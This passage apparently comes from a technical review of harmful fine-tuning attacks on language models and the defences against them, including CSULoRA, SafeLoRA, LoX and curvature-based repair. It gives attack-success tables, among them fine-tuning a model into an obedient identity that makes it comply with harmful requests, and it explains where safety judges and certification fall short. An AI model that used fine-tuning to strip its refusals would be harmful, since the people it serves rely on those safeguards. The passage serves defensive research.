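Their program compares the aligned model with its predecessor to estimate which inputs and outputs of each layer matter for alignment. It then splits the adapter into four parts, according to whether each part lies within the aligned inputs, the aligned outputs, both or neither. It keeps the part that lies within both and multiplies each of the others by

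1/(1 + E/(E_both + 0.05E_total))

where E is that part's squared size. If the fully aligned part has 10 percent of the total and another part has 60 percent, the program multiplies the larger part by 0.2. Even if the whole adapter lies outside the aligned directions, the multiplier is still 1/21. This step therefore never removes a harmful change completely, and its effect depends on the size of the original adapter.

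To test the method, the team fine-tuned two models on 20,000 examples, 5 percent of them unsafe. *Attack success* is the percentage of harmful requests a model did not refuse, and the task score measures how well it followed detailed instructions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Llama, task score | Gemma-3-4B, attack success | Gemma, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.69 | 73.57 | 2.50 | 76.50 |
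| Ordinary adapter | 60.58 | 82.96 | 48.85 | 84.42 |
| SafeLoRA | 62.12 | 80.89 | 4.04 | 85.06 |
| RESTA | 5.19 | 66.47 | 6.54 | 63.57 |
| CSULoRA | 1.73 | 79.20 | 1.35 | 85.78 |

CSULoRA kept most of the gain on Llama and all of it on Gemma. With the same threshold on both models, SafeLoRA worked well on Gemma but did not work at all on Llama. A developer who had tested SafeLoRA only on Gemma would have had good reason to trust it and could not have predicted that it would fail on Llama.

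### Strengthening the base policy and repairing it

A developer can also try to widen the safety margin before anyone fine-tunes the model. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights before alignment from the weights after it, found the strongest directions of the difference, and moved the weights further along them. They used six directions in each weight matrix and added 1.25 times the original change in those directions. This requires no extra training. The table gives attack success after fine-tuning a version of Llama-2-7B.

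| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX | Safety examples added instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Openly harmful answers | 63% | 9% | 57% |
| Training the model to adopt an obedient identity | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |

Accuracy on school maths fell only from 37.1 to 36.5 percent. Perin and colleagues attribute the improvement to moving the model from a narrow valley into a flatter area, which resembles Sontag's redesign of a base policy in the small-gain section. The protection is partial, and the model with LoX still complied with 42 percent of harmful requests after the last attack. Adding safety examples defended better against three of the attacks, but it cannot help when an attacker controls the fine-tuning.

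In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) use curvature to repair a model's safety after fine-tuning. They find that fine-tuning largely preserves the shape of the loss for harmful content, which suggests that it displaces safe behaviour without erasing it. Their method uses second-order information to make harmful answers less likely while affecting performance on the new task as little as possible. They report fewer harmful responses across several model families, with equal or better task performance. Springer and colleagues call for this kind of curvature-aware method, but because it acts after fine-tuning, it does not limit how far training can move the model.

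### Reading safety scores alongside capability

A low attack success rate can mean that a defence works, or only that the model has learned little or become worse at following instructions. RESTA brought attack success down to about 5 percent on Llama, but left the model worse at the task than before fine-tuning. Conversely, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can look unsafe because it no longer answers coherently.

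They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Two of the datasets required one-word or one-letter answers. Some models overfitted to this format and also answered harmful requests with single characters. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single character can't help anyone do harm.

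The choice of judge affected the results even when the answers were coherent. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, while another evaluator checks whether the model complied with the request, and the two led to different conclusions about the same fine-tuned models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that developers should choose training settings to meet a measurable task goal, then report safety at that level of capability. This would also make it possible to compare defences, which now often use different layers, learning rates, prompts and judges.

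The same problem affects the edge of the safety basin. Peng and colleagues looked for refusal phrases, so their method counts gibberish as a successful attack. They checked that Llama 2 remained fluent up to a change of about 0.4, so the loss of refusals at smaller changes was real. Beyond that, their measurements can't distinguish an unsafe model from one that produces gibberish.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes and then improved. Both 8-billion-weight models ended up about as safe as they began. This is consistent with a theorem about the very beginning of training, but it means that one shouldn't extrapolate fourth-power growth over a whole run.

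### Whether any of this is a certificate

None of these methods provides a certificate comparable to a control margin. The theorem of Chen, Shen and colleagues comes closest, and its limit on distance would be easy to enforce, since a program can measure how far the weights have moved and scale the change back. But no available value of L covers every direction and every relevant prompt. Peng and colleagues averaged their safety scores over three random directions, and experiments like these can only give a lower bound on L. Multiplying slope bounds layer by layer would give an upper bound, but probably one so high that it would permit almost no fine-tuning.

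Developers can instead certify the finished model statistically. If it refuses all of 520 randomly chosen harmful requests, its true failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of request, or to the same model after more training. If the failure rate grew with the fourth power of training time, doubling the training time after a clean test could raise the rate from 0.58 percent to about 9 percent. At the edge of a basin, it could rise to nearly 100 percent between one test and the next.

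A sudden edge is less of a problem for feedback control than the objection suggests, because a developer can save the weights before each round of training and restore them if a test fails, whereas an aircraft cannot return to the state it was in a second ago. The procedure therefore transfers well to a model that its developer trains and tests before release, even though the mathematical guarantee does not. It offers much less protection for a model that keeps learning while people use it, because the new weights are in use before anyone has tested them.
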